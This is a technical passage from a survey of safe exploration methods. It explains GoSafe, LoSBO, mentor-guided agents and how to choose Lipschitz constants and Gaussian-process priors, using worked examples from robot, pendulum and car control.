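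2. It varies the starting state as well, in order to learn from which states each of its safe controllers still works. These controllers become its backup policies.
3. It tries a setting from outside the safe set and monitors the state. If the state reaches the border of the region from which some backup policy is safe, the agent switches to that policy.

In the example with the gap, the agent might try a gain of 5. The state drifts towards the border, so the agent switches back to a gain of 2.5, which is already known to bring the system under control. Later it tries 7, and the whole run stays within the monitored region without any intervention, so 7 is safe. The agent then returns to the first stage and explores around 7 as a new seed. An interrupted run doesn't prove that the setting was unsafe, so the agent may try it again once its backup policies cover more states.

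Besides a safe seed, the guarantee requires the agent to observe the full state often enough to react and to have a bound on how quickly safety changes with both the state and the setting. Because the agent stores states on a grid, the seed's margin must also be large enough to cover every state that rounds to the same grid point. Finding the best setting also requires that a run with that setting never leave the region the agent can learn to monitor. If the best controller swings the robot outside this region before settling, GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

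Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a pole attached to a motor-driven rotating arm. The agent tuned two gains and had to keep both the pole and the arm within 90° of their central positions. It spent 20 experiments on the first stage and 100 on the second before it began looking for new regions. Most of the later trials ended early with a switch to a backup policy, but the agent eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. The improvement was small for so many extra experiments, but it shows that the method can cross a gap between safe regions on a real machine.

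### Getting backup policies for free

In the second stage, the agent explores a grid of states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. GoSafeOpt, a version developed by Sukhija and colleagues, avoids this by using every state the agent passes through in a safe run. If a controller was safe from the start of the run, it is also safe from any state along the way, because what happens next depends only on the current state. The agent can therefore store each visited state with the controller that was running, without extra experiments.

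During a risky trial, the agent compares the current state with the stored ones. It continues only if some stored controller has a proven margin of at least L × (r + m), where r is the distance to the stored state, m is the furthest the robot can move between two readings and L now measures how fast safety changes with the state. Suppose the margin is 0.5, L is 2 and m is 0.05. At a distance of 0.20 the required margin is exactly 0.5, so the trial continues. At 0.25 it would be 0.6, so the agent switches to the stored controller. That controller is still safe at this point, because the distance alone requires a margin of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which it has. Including m in the test ensures that the agent switches before the robot has moved too far for the stored controller to keep it safe.

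This argument works for limits that apply at each moment, such as a minimum distance from a wall. It fails for a limit on a quantity added up over the whole run, because the trial and the rescue might each stay within the limit but exceed it together.

In 20 simulated runs of a reaching task, each with 200 experiments, GoSafeOpt found the separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best performance found by exhaustive search, while SafeOpt hardly improved on its seed. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's experiments were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. The few failures occurred during ordinary local exploration, not the risky trials, and Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. Since the backup policies worked, this suggests that the error bounds were at fault.

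GoSafeOpt broke no constraints in three runs of 50 experiments each on a real seven-jointed arm that had to follow a path near a wall. It started from a seed with 60% of the manufacturer's reference gains and ended with gains 20% above the reference in two directions, which followed the path more accurately. Three runs are too few to say much about rare failures, and the researchers concede that their assumptions are hard to verify in practice. Besides the seed, they had to supply the model's parameters. They used a simulator to find a range for these and then adjusted some of them in careful trials on the arm.

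### A policy known to be safe, and a policy known to exist

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, analyse how much it helps to already have a safe policy when the constraint is on expected cost. The agent acts in episodes of fixed length in a world with finitely many states, and its expected cost per episode must not exceed a budget d. The transition probabilities, rewards and costs are unknown.

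Suppose the designer supplies a policy π₀ and its expected cost c₀, which is below the budget d. The agent begins by running π₀ repeatedly. After each episode it computes a pessimistic estimate of the cost, which is the observed average plus an allowance for uncertainty. At first this estimate may exceed the budget even for π₀, so the agent has only the designer's assurance that π₀ is safe. Once the estimate for π₀ falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d, policies close to π₀ also have pessimistic costs within the budget. From then on, the agent chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. With high probability it stays within the budget in every episode, and its regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

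The slack d − c₀ matters here too. The main term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(d − c₀), so halving the slack doubles that term. If the slack is below 1, halving it also roughly quadruples the bound on the number of episodes in which the agent only repeats π₀.

In the second case, the designer knows that some policy has expected cost c₀ but not which one, so the agent has no safe way to begin. Liu and colleagues let the agent use optimistic cost estimates but tighten its cost limit by an amount that starts large and shrinks as it learns. The tightening eventually offsets the early violations, and with high probability the total violation stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes. Earlier methods for this problem allowed the total to grow as the square root of the number of episodes.

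That total allows the kind of cancelling that Stradi and colleagues objected to, in which episodes under budget offset episodes over it. With a budget of 1, an episode with a cost of 3 followed by two with a cost of 0 gives a total violation of zero. Knowing that a safe policy exists helps a designer limit violations, but preventing them requires having an actual safe policy.

### Seeds that expire

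All of this assumes that a safe setting stays safe. Wheels wear down and dust builds up on a slope, so a seed may become unsafe even if the agent makes no mistake. If g can fall by at most 0.02 per day, a seed with a margin of 0.3 remains safe for 15 days without a new measurement, while a seed with no margin could become unsafe on the first day.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that an agent can adapt to such changes without ever violating a constraint. In each round t, the agent chooses an action x before learning that round's loss function and constraint function gₜ. As with Sridharan and Yoo, an action is safe if gₜ(x) ≤ 0. The proof requires three pieces of prior knowledge: an action that is safe in the first round, a limit v on how much the constraint can change between consecutive rounds, and a guarantee that every round has an action that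 is safe by a fixed margin.

The simplest version of their method tightens the previous round's constraint by v, so the agent picks the action with the lowest previous loss among those that satisfy gₜ₋₁(x) + v ≤ 0. Since the constraint can rise by at most v, the action is still safe when the new constraint arrives. The fixed margin ensures that at least one action satisfies the tightened constraint.

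Performance depends on how fast the environment changes. The regret bound grows as √((F + vT)T), where T is the number of rounds and F limits the total change in the losses. If v stays constant as T grows, the bound is proportional to T, so the agent, though still safe, may never match the best available action. Unlike a rover, the agent sees the whole constraint function after each round, not just a noisy measurement at the action it took. An agent that learned only about the places it visited would have to keep returning to old ones to check that they were still safe.

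### A mentor who explores for the agent

If nobody can write down a safe seed, a person or an existing program may still be able to act safely. Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues propose in response to their theorem, relies on such a mentor for all its exploring. The mentor doesn't need to be especially good at the task.

Mentee starts with a probability for each possible world and each policy the mentor might be following. At every step it calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds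 the mentor's, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

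The experiment still required knowledge of the traps' locations, which a safe seed would otherwise have provided. The mentor had this knowledge and could use it without having to write it down. The guarantee covers only exploration, which it makes as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own to earn reward, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee its safety overall.

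### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent meant to fill that gap. It considers the most probable worlds, taken in order until they account for, say, 95% of its belief. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these worlds is highest. It asks a mentor for help if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if the worst case is a reward of zero whatever it does.

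Suppose the rover has never driven into a crater. Imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the rover drives into a crater, and that gives no reward ever after. A similar world can be imagined for any event that has never happened. As long as the rover stays out of craters, its observations fit both worlds equally well, so the imaginary one never loses probability relative to the real one. If the rover is pessimistic enough to keep this world on its list, driving into a crater has a worst-case value of zero, and it will choose something else or ask the mentor. The proof that exploring agents come to harm also used an imaginary world, but one with a wonderful reward for the tenth descent rather than a disaster.

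The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − q)/w, where q is the share of its belief that the agent takes into account and w is the initial probability of the imaginary world. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% means leaving out less than one part in 100 million of the agent's belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at first, since this could raise the probability of the true world and, with it, that of the imaginary one.

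The designers do not have to describe the disasters they worry about, as long as those events are simple enough for the agent's models of the world to detect. In the limit, the agent still does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also improve on the mentor's choices. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions and one yields twice the reward, the agent comes to favour that one.

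But the agent is just as cautious about new things that would have been good, and it can learn about them only if the mentor tries them. The calculation is also intractable for any rich set of possible worlds, so no one can run the agent as it stands.

Both agents need a mentor who will not cause a disaster, though the mentor does not have to recognise one in advance. A supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, like the person who watched the Atari agent in *Trial without Error*, has the harder job of recognising danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken it. Cohen and colleagues still prefer blocking where the supervisor can reliably spot risky actions, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

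### Stopping, and accepting some failures

An emergency stop used in place of a seed is a backup policy, so the designer has to know from which states it is safe. A rover can stop on firm, level ground but may slide if it stops on loose sand. For the Furuta pendulum, cutting the power would itself cause a failure, so GoSafe has to switch to a controller that keeps the pole balanced.

The robot also has to start stopping early enough. If it moves at 1 metre per second and reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds, it may travel 0.1 metres between readings. If it also needs 0.5 metres to brake, it must begin braking at least 0.6 metres from the edge. The designer therefore needs to know the robot's top speed and braking distance, and the robot must be able to detect the edge from that far away.

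An agent that stops safely still doesn't know what lies beyond the point where it stopped. The learner that Liaw and Plaut studied could abstain without penalty in every round, but it still had no safe way to find out what it was missing. A stopped robot may also need someone to fetch it before it can try anything else, which is easy in a laboratory but impossible on Mars.

Where crashes are tolerable, designers can let the agent fail. Baumann and colleagues compared GoSafe with a common method that discourages settings predicted to be unsafe but does not rule them out. This method found an equally good pendulum controller after 28 experiments in one run and 18 in another, far fewer than GoSafe needed, but it had 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second. On a simulated path-following task for the robot arm, Sukhija and colleagues found that the same method performed about as well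 as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe experiments per run, while GoSafeOpt had none.

Baumann and colleagues also mention a compromise, which is to let the agent explore outside its initial safe region until it has failed a fixed number of times. To set that number, the designer has to know the most damage a single failure could do and be sure that the system can start again afterwards. A laboratory pendulum meets both conditions, because someone can set the pole upright again, but a rover that could get stuck in a crater does not.

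## Bounding how fast safety can change: the Lipschitz constant

SafeOpt expands from its safe seed using a limit L on how much the safety function can change per unit of distance, so its safety depends on L being correct.

A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d measures the distance between them. On a graph of g, no line joining two points of the curve is steeper than L. If a number L meets this condition, so does every larger number. A designer who doesn't know the exact value can therefore choose one that is probably too high.

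### From one reading to a safe neighbourhood

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function in few trials, using a statistical model to choose each one. SafeOpt is one such algorithm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) presents another, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), whose safety depends only on a safe seed, the Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error. LoSBO differs from SafeOpt mainly in how it decides which inputs are safe.

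Suppose the agent tries an input x₀ and reads a safety value y, with an error of at most E. The true value g(x₀) is then at least y − E. Moving a distance d(x₀, x) away can lower it by at most L · d(x₀, x), so the agent certifies every x for which

y − E − L · d(x₀, x) ≥ h.

If the safety threshold h is 0 and the agent reads 0.7 at x₀ with an error of at most 0.1, then with L = 2 it can certify every point within (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3 of x₀ as safe. With L = 6, that radius is only 0.1.

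The proof that the agent never tries an unsafe input is a short induction. The initial safe set is safe by assumption. Suppose that everything the agent has certified so far is safe. It tries only certified inputs, so its next trial x₀ is safe. For any x that it certifies as a result,

g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L · d(x₀, x) ≥ y − E − L · d(x₀, x) ≥ h,

so the enlarged set is safe as well, and the same argument covers the next trial.

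This guarantee holds with certainty because the errors have a hard limit. The proof does not use the statistical model. LoSBO uses the model only to choose among inputs already certified as safe, so a poor model may lead to wasted trials but not unsafe ones. However, Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it does not on some unusual functions.

They also point out that g may be only just above the threshold at the edge of the certified region, so a reading there can fall below the threshold even though the input is safe. If such a reading triggers an emergency stop, the designer may prefer to set E to twice the true error limit. Every newly certified input then has enough margin to keep its readings above the threshold, but the certified region is smaller.

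An error in L is more serious. In the example above, the agent might use L = 2 when the true constant is 4. If the safety value at x₀ is 0.6, it could then fall by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, to −0.6, at the edge of the certified region. The agent would still consider it safe to go there.

### How the certified region grows

Each new trial near the edge can extend the region. Suppose the true safety function is g(x) = 1 − x, so that inputs from 0 to 1 are safe, and the agent starts at 0. It uses L = 2 and E = 0.1, and its readings happen to be exact. If it always tries the furthest certified input, the first four trials go as follows:

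| Input tried | Reading | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.788 |
| 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.844 |

The region approaches 0.9, where the reading equals the error limit and so certifies no new inputs. The inputs between 0.9 and 1 are safe, but the agent never learns this. Each trial halves the remaining distance to 0.9, so the agent gets within 0.01 of it after 7 trials. With L = 6, it would need 25 trials.

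A high L only slows this agent down, but it can stop an agent that chooses from a grid of inputs, as SafeOpt and LoSBO do. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, the safe set stops growing when the certified radius no longer reaches the next point. The agent gets as far as 0.8 with L = 2 but only to 0.4 with L = 6. The designer can choose a finer grid, but Fiedler and colleagues consider grids impractical for more than about three parameters, so they propose a variant of LoSBO that doesn't use one. It treats the safe set as overlapping balls, one around each tried input, and searches for the next trial inside each ball.

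No other method could safely certify more from the same information. Control engineers have long used the same two assumptions, a known L and a known error limit E, in an approach called set-membership identification. It keeps every function that has Lipschitz constant L and agrees with each reading to within E, which is exactly the set of plausible models. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) restates a 2004 theorem by Milanese and Novara that gives the highest and lowest values of these functions. At any input x, the lowest value is the largest y − E − L · d over all readings, and the highest is the smallest y + E + L · d.

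Suppose the agent has read 0.7 at input 0 and 0.5 at input 0.2, again with L = 2 and E = 0.1. For input 0.3, the first reading gives a range of 0 to 1.4 and the second gives 0.2 to 0.8, so the true value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower limit, computed at every input, is itself a plausible safety function, so if LoSBO does not certify an input, at least one function that fits everything the agent knows makes that input unsafe.

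### Cliffs, units and uneven slopes

A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, because the change in its value across the jump does not shrink as the distance between the inputs does. Contact between solid objects can have a finite constant, but one so large that it is nearly as unhelpful. Suppose a robot hand must not press on a surface with a force above 5 newtons, and the surface pushes back with 10,000 newtons for each metre the hand moves into it. While the hand is in the air, the force is zero, and each reading of zero certifies only another half a millimetre of movement as safe.

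On a grid, every safety function has a Lipschitz constant, because neighbouring cells cannot be arbitrarily close together, but the constant may be too large to be useful. Murali and colleagues assume a known L for their rover's safety function, g(s) = −tan α. A flat cell has g = 0, and the threshold for a slope of 29° is about −0.55. Even with exact measurements, LoSBO's rule can certify a neighbour of a flat cell only if L is at most 0.55 per cell. Using such an L means assuming that no flat cell borders one that is too steep. A Lipschitz bound helps only with hazards that develop gradually, so it doesn't help with a sharp crater rim.

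LoSBO also works for some functions that have no Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues observe that the proof still holds if the designer replaces L · d with another continuous function of distance that starts at zero and keeps increasing. This covers functions such as √x, but not functions with jumps. Although √x becomes infinitely steep at 0, its values at two points a distance d apart never differ by more than √d.

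The value of L also depends on the units. If a designer rescales a controller gain that runs from 0 to 10 so that it runs from 0 to 1, an L of 2 becomes 20. Keeping the old value would make every certified radius ten times too large. With several parameters, the designer must also choose how to combine their changes into one distance. Suppose g can change by 10 per unit of one gain but by only 0.1 per unit of another. With ordinary distance, L has to be about 10, so a margin of 0.5 allows a move of only 0.05 in either gain, even though a move of 5 in the second gain alone would be safe. Measuring each gain in units that reflect its effect avoids this unnecessary limit, but the designer has to know the effects first. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead takes the distance from a kernel, which replaces L with a bound on the function's complexity.

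A single constant is similarly wasteful when g is steep in one place and gentle elsewhere, because it has to cover the steepest part. If g changes by up to 10 per unit in one corner and by up to 0.5 everywhere else, a constant of 10 makes the agent 20 times more cautious than necessary outside that corner. Some researchers use local constants, but the designer then has to know where the steep part is.

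Certifying a whole region also takes many more trials as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1, every trial certifies a radius of 0.1, and the distance between two settings is the largest difference in any one parameter. Each trial then covers a fifth of each parameter's range, so covering the whole region takes at least 5 trials for one parameter, 125 for three and 15,625 for six. An agent can find a good setting without covering everything, but it can't use the Lipschitz bound alone to decide which parts to skip.

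### Bounding the dynamics instead

All these examples bound how fast g changes. A designer can instead bound how fast the dynamics change. If f gives the next state, a Lipschitz constant for f means that similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states. The rover needs a bound on g, and the drone among known obstacles needs a bound on f.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows why an assumption of this kind is necessary. The agent acts only where every possible next state is one from which it can remain safe. To enlarge this region, it must rule out possible outcomes outside the region using only data from inside it. It can do this only if the dynamics are continuous in some way.

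Suppose an action has taken the system from state 0.5 to state 0.6, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L of 2. The same action from state 0.6 must then lead to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. If the agent knows how to stay safe from every state in that range, it may take the action. Yang and colleagues alternate between narrowing the possible outcomes and enlarging the safe region until neither changes. They advise choosing an L at least as large as the true constant, because with a smaller one the agent might rule out the true dynamics.

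Even with a correct L, working out everything the data imply can be very hard. To keep a next state as possible, the agent has to find at least one complete description of the dynamics that includes it and satisfies the Lipschitz bound everywhere. Yang and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm uses a simpler test to rule out next states. It may keep some impossible ones, which makes the agent more cautious but not less safe.

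A bound on the dynamics covers only one step, and errors can build up when the agent plans further ahead. Let e be the gap between the predicted and true states at some step. If the model's prediction for a single step is always within ε of the truth, the gap after the next step is at most Le + ε. The old gap grows by a factor of up to L, and the model adds a new error of up to ε. Starting from an exactly known state, the gap after T steps is therefore at most

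ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹),

which equals ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1) if L is not 1. For a one-step error of 0.01, the limits are:

| L | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10.2 | 10,486 |

These are worst cases, and real errors often partly cancel. But an agent that must be safe under every plausible model has to plan for the worst case, so with L = 2 it can't certify safety much beyond the first few steps. If a controller pulls nearby states together, the controlled system's constant L may be below 1, and the gap then stays below ε/(1 − L) for runs of any length.

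SafeOpt and LoSBO avoid this calculation by treating each run as a single trial. But a small change in a setting can still have a large effect by the end of a long run, and the designer has to allow for this when choosing L for the safety function.

### Physics, simulators and a test car

Sometimes a designer can calculate L from physics. A robot that needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second slows down by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/2 metres, which changes with speed at a rate of v. L is therefore 1 for speeds up to 1 metre per second, and 2 for speeds up to 2. If the brakes are half as effective on sand, both values double. The designer therefore has to know the robot's highest speed and the worst surface it will meet.

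For more complicated systems, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests using physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulator to estimate the Lipschitz constant. A designer can run the simulator on a grid of settings and find the steepest slope between neighbouring points. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly a system's output responds to changes in its inputs. The function may be steeper between the grid points, so for their artificial test functions Fiedler and colleagues added 10% to the slope they found.

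If there is only one parameter and the designer knows how fast the slope can change, they can calculate a safe amount to add to the steepest measured slope. The average slope between two neighboring grid points equals the true slope somewhere between them. If the slope changes by at most 20 per unit and the points are 0.05 apart, the steepest true slope exceeds the steepest measured one by at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. Adding this amount corrects for the gaps in the grid but not for differences between the simulator and the real machine.

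In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used simulation and expert judgement to choose L for an Opel Astra that steered itself round a test track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour. The agent tuned the steering controller under two constraints, each with its own Lipschitz constant. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and after a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre it had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second, a limit meant to catch a controller that makes the car oscillate. The agent tried only settings that its rule certified for both constraints.

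The researchers scaled every parameter to between 0 and 1. When the agent tuned one parameter, they used L = 4 for the first constraint and L = 1.5 for the second. When it tuned three, they raised the first constant to 10. The car broke neither constraint in 15 trials with one parameter and 13 with three, and its measured performance improved by about 70% in the first experiment and by a further 28% in the second.

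These results show that constants chosen in this way can let the agent explore enough to learn. They are weaker evidence that the constants were correct, because an L that is too low causes harm only if the agent reaches a place where the safety function is steeper than L. Communication faults also gave the agent some false readings. The safety proof does not cover readings that are wrong by more than E, so the absence of violations in those trials may have been partly luck.

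### Estimating L from data

An agent could instead try to learn L from its own measurements. The classical estimator, proposed by Strongin in 1973, calculates the slope between every pair of tried inputs, takes the steepest and multiplies it by a chosen factor. Measurement errors can make the slope between two very close inputs appear enormous. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the maximum output error from the difference in readings and adding twice the maximum input error to the distance. Suppose the agent reads 0.7 at one input and 0.1 at another input 0.1 away, with output errors of up to 0.1 and no input errors. The true constant must then be at least (0.6 − 0.2)/0.1 = 4.

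This rules out L = 2, but it doesn't show that L = 4 is high enough. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that data can give only a lower limit on L unless they include every input, because the function may be steepest at inputs nobody has tried.

Guarantees for estimates of L therefore tend to be weaker than they sound. With the method from 2020, 300 independent random comparisons are enough to be 95% confident that the estimate holds for at least 99% of further comparisons. The remaining 1% could include comparisons across the edge of a cliff, where safety changes sharply. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds its estimate up to the next value on a fixed list and proves that random sampling eventually produces a valid constant. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the true constant is 3.9, the estimate becomes valid as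 soon as the data include a slope above 2, but the agent cannot tell when this has happened.

Huang calculates how many measurements an accurate estimate requires. The results assume a known limit K on the function's second derivatives, which measure how fast its slopes change. Without some such assumption, a narrow spike could always hide between the measurements. If each of d inputs covers a range of length M, and the measurements are exact, then guaranteeing an error below ε for every function of this kind takes at least

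(MK / 20ε)ᵈ

measurements. With M = 1, K = 100 and ε = 0.5, this is 10 measurements for one input, 1,000 for three and a million for six. Noise makes the task harder still. With normally distributed errors and randomly chosen inputs, the number grows roughly as 1/εᵈ⁺⁴, so halving ε for three inputs takes about 128 times as many measurements, compared with 8 times when measurements are exact. Huang also gives an algorithm that matches both rates, so they are the best possible under these assumptions. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) likewise finds that the number of random samples needed in the worst case rises steeply with the number of inputs.

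All of these results assume that the learner can measure anywhere, which an agent that must stay safe cannot do. Suppose g equals 0.6 throughout the initial safe set and falls with a slope of 4 outside it. The agent's estimate of L will be 0 however many measurements it takes inside the set, and multiplying by a safety factor leaves it at 0. LoSBO's rule would then certify every input as safe, although g drops below 0 just beyond a distance of 0.15 from the initial set.

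Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Murali and colleagues describe L as more intuitive to estimate from data than the complexity bounds that Gaussian-process methods use, and Baumann and colleagues also mention approximating it from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates where no violation is acceptable, because taking the measurements would already have to be safe. Their objection seems decisive for an agent that collects its own data, but it does not apply to data from a simulator or from a spare robot that the designers can risk breaking. The designers then have to justify assuming that the real machine's safety function is no steeper than the one they measured.

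## Choosing a Gaussian-process prior: kernel, norm bound and noise

LoSBO calculates a lower limit on an untried input's safety from each reading separately, then uses the highest limit to decide whether the input counts as safe. If safety varies smoothly, combining the readings gives more information. For example, two good readings on either side of an untried input make a sharp dip between them unlikely. A designer can express this knowledge with a Gaussian process (GP), which requires stronger assumptions than a Lipschitz constant.

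### Predicting from similarity

A GP models the values of an unknown function at different inputs as random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a prior mean, the best guess of the function's value at each input before any data arrive, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the values at x and x′. A high covariance means the designer expects the two values to be similar. If the covariance is close to zero, a reading at one input gives almost no information about the value at the other. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes the kernel as an assumption about how smooth the function is and how fast it changes.

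A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel equals 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Each controller setting can have its own length scale, which avoids the problem of one Lipschitz constant having to serve settings with very different effects.

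Suppose the agent has tried inputs x₁, …, xₜ and collected the readings in a vector y. If the prior mean is zero, the GP's predicted value μ and standard deviation σ at any input x are given by

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tried input, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation is small near tried inputs and returns to its original value far from them. The second formula does not contain the readings, so even a very surprising reading leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

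The agent then forms the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β is the confidence multiplier, and accepts x as safe if the lower end is at or above the threshold h.

### One reading, two length scales

Let the threshold be 0 and the noise variance 0.01. The agent has read y = 1 at x = 0 and wants to know whether x = 0.5 is safe. With only one reading, the formulas reduce to μ = k/1.01 and σ² = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the kernel value between 0 and 0.5. With β = 2, two length scales give these results:

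| | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel value between 0 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Predicted value | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Lower bound | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Decision | refuse | accept |

The difference comes entirely from the kernel. The agent also can't tell from its reading which length scale is right, because a reading of 1 is equally probable under both.

Under this kernel, the slope at any given input has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale. A designer who chooses ℓ = 2 is therefore about 95% sure that the slope at any given input lies between −1 and 1. One who knows that safety can fall by 3 per unit of input should choose a shorter length scale.

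In practice, people often fit the length scale to data by choosing the value that makes the readings most probable. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that their guarantees do not directly cover this practice, because the guarantees assume a correct kernel from the start. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) partially address this problem in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* by fitting the kernel to the data but allowing only parameter values for which the slopes of the GP's functions match what the designer already knows.

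### Why two standard deviations are not a guarantee

If the true function is a random draw from the GP, the lower end of a two-standard-deviation interval at one input chosen in advance is above the true value only 2.3% of the time. But the agent relies on the intervals at many inputs, so the chances of an error add up, as they do when a guarantee covers each time step separately. The agent also updates its intervals after every trial and uses earlier readings to choose which input to try next, so it has many more opportunities to be wrong.

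A particular robot has one safety function, which stays the same when the engineers repeat the experiment, and only the measurement errors vary. The 95% describes the designer's beliefs about which function the robot might have, not how often an agent on this robot will make a mistake.

Implementations have nevertheless used constant multipliers. Fiedler and colleagues report that Turchetta's group used 2, Baumann's 3 and Sukhija's 4. None of these numbers follows from a property of the robot that an engineer could check. In a simulation with the correct kernel, a multiplier of 2 led SafeOpt to try unsafe inputs in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

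### Measuring how complicated a function is

To bound the error for a fixed function, the designer has to limit how complicated that function may be. Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The space contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs,

f(x) = a₁k(x, c₁) + a₂k(x, c₂) + …,

together with the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its RKHS norm ‖f‖. For a finite sum, the squared norm is the total of aᵢaⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs i and j. With the squared-exponential kernel, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A function that changes quickly needs large bumps of opposite sign that almost cancel, and these give it a large norm. The designer supplies a number B and assumes that ‖f‖ ≤ B.

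The norm bound B limits both the height and the slope of f. With the squared-exponential kernel, f stays between −B and B. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses the fact that a norm bound implies a Lipschitz constant, which for this kernel is B/ℓ, where ℓ is the lengthscale. If B = 1.5, the slope is at most 1.5 when ℓ = 1 and at most 0.75 when ℓ = 2.

The designer therefore can't choose B without considering the length scale ℓ. A function that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.5 has a norm of at least 2.1 if ℓ = 1, but at least 4.1 if ℓ = 2, so a bound of B = 3 excludes this function only in the second case. If a simulator shows such a drop when ℓ = 2, B must be at least 4.1. As with Lipschitz constants, data can only give a lower limit on B.

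In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to turn engineering knowledge into a norm bound. They later developed LoSBO largely because they considered such a bound hard to justify. Engineers can at least picture the steepest slope of a safety function, but very few have any intuition for its RKHS norm.

Some functions have no finite norm under a given kernel. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, note that the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel contains only analytic functions. The values of an analytic function on any short interval determine it everywhere. Whatever B the designer chooses, this excludes a safety function that equals 0.6 throughout the initial safe set and drops below that value outside it, and a contact force that is zero while a robot hand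 is in the air and positive once it touches something. Matérn kernels, another common family, have an extra parameter ν that lets the designer allow rougher functions.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) notes that if the agent chooses from a finite list of inputs, as SafeOpt does, every function on that list has a finite norm under a suitable kernel. But the norm may be far larger than any bound B that would let the agent explore.

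### A multiplier that holds everywhere

Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that the designer can use

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

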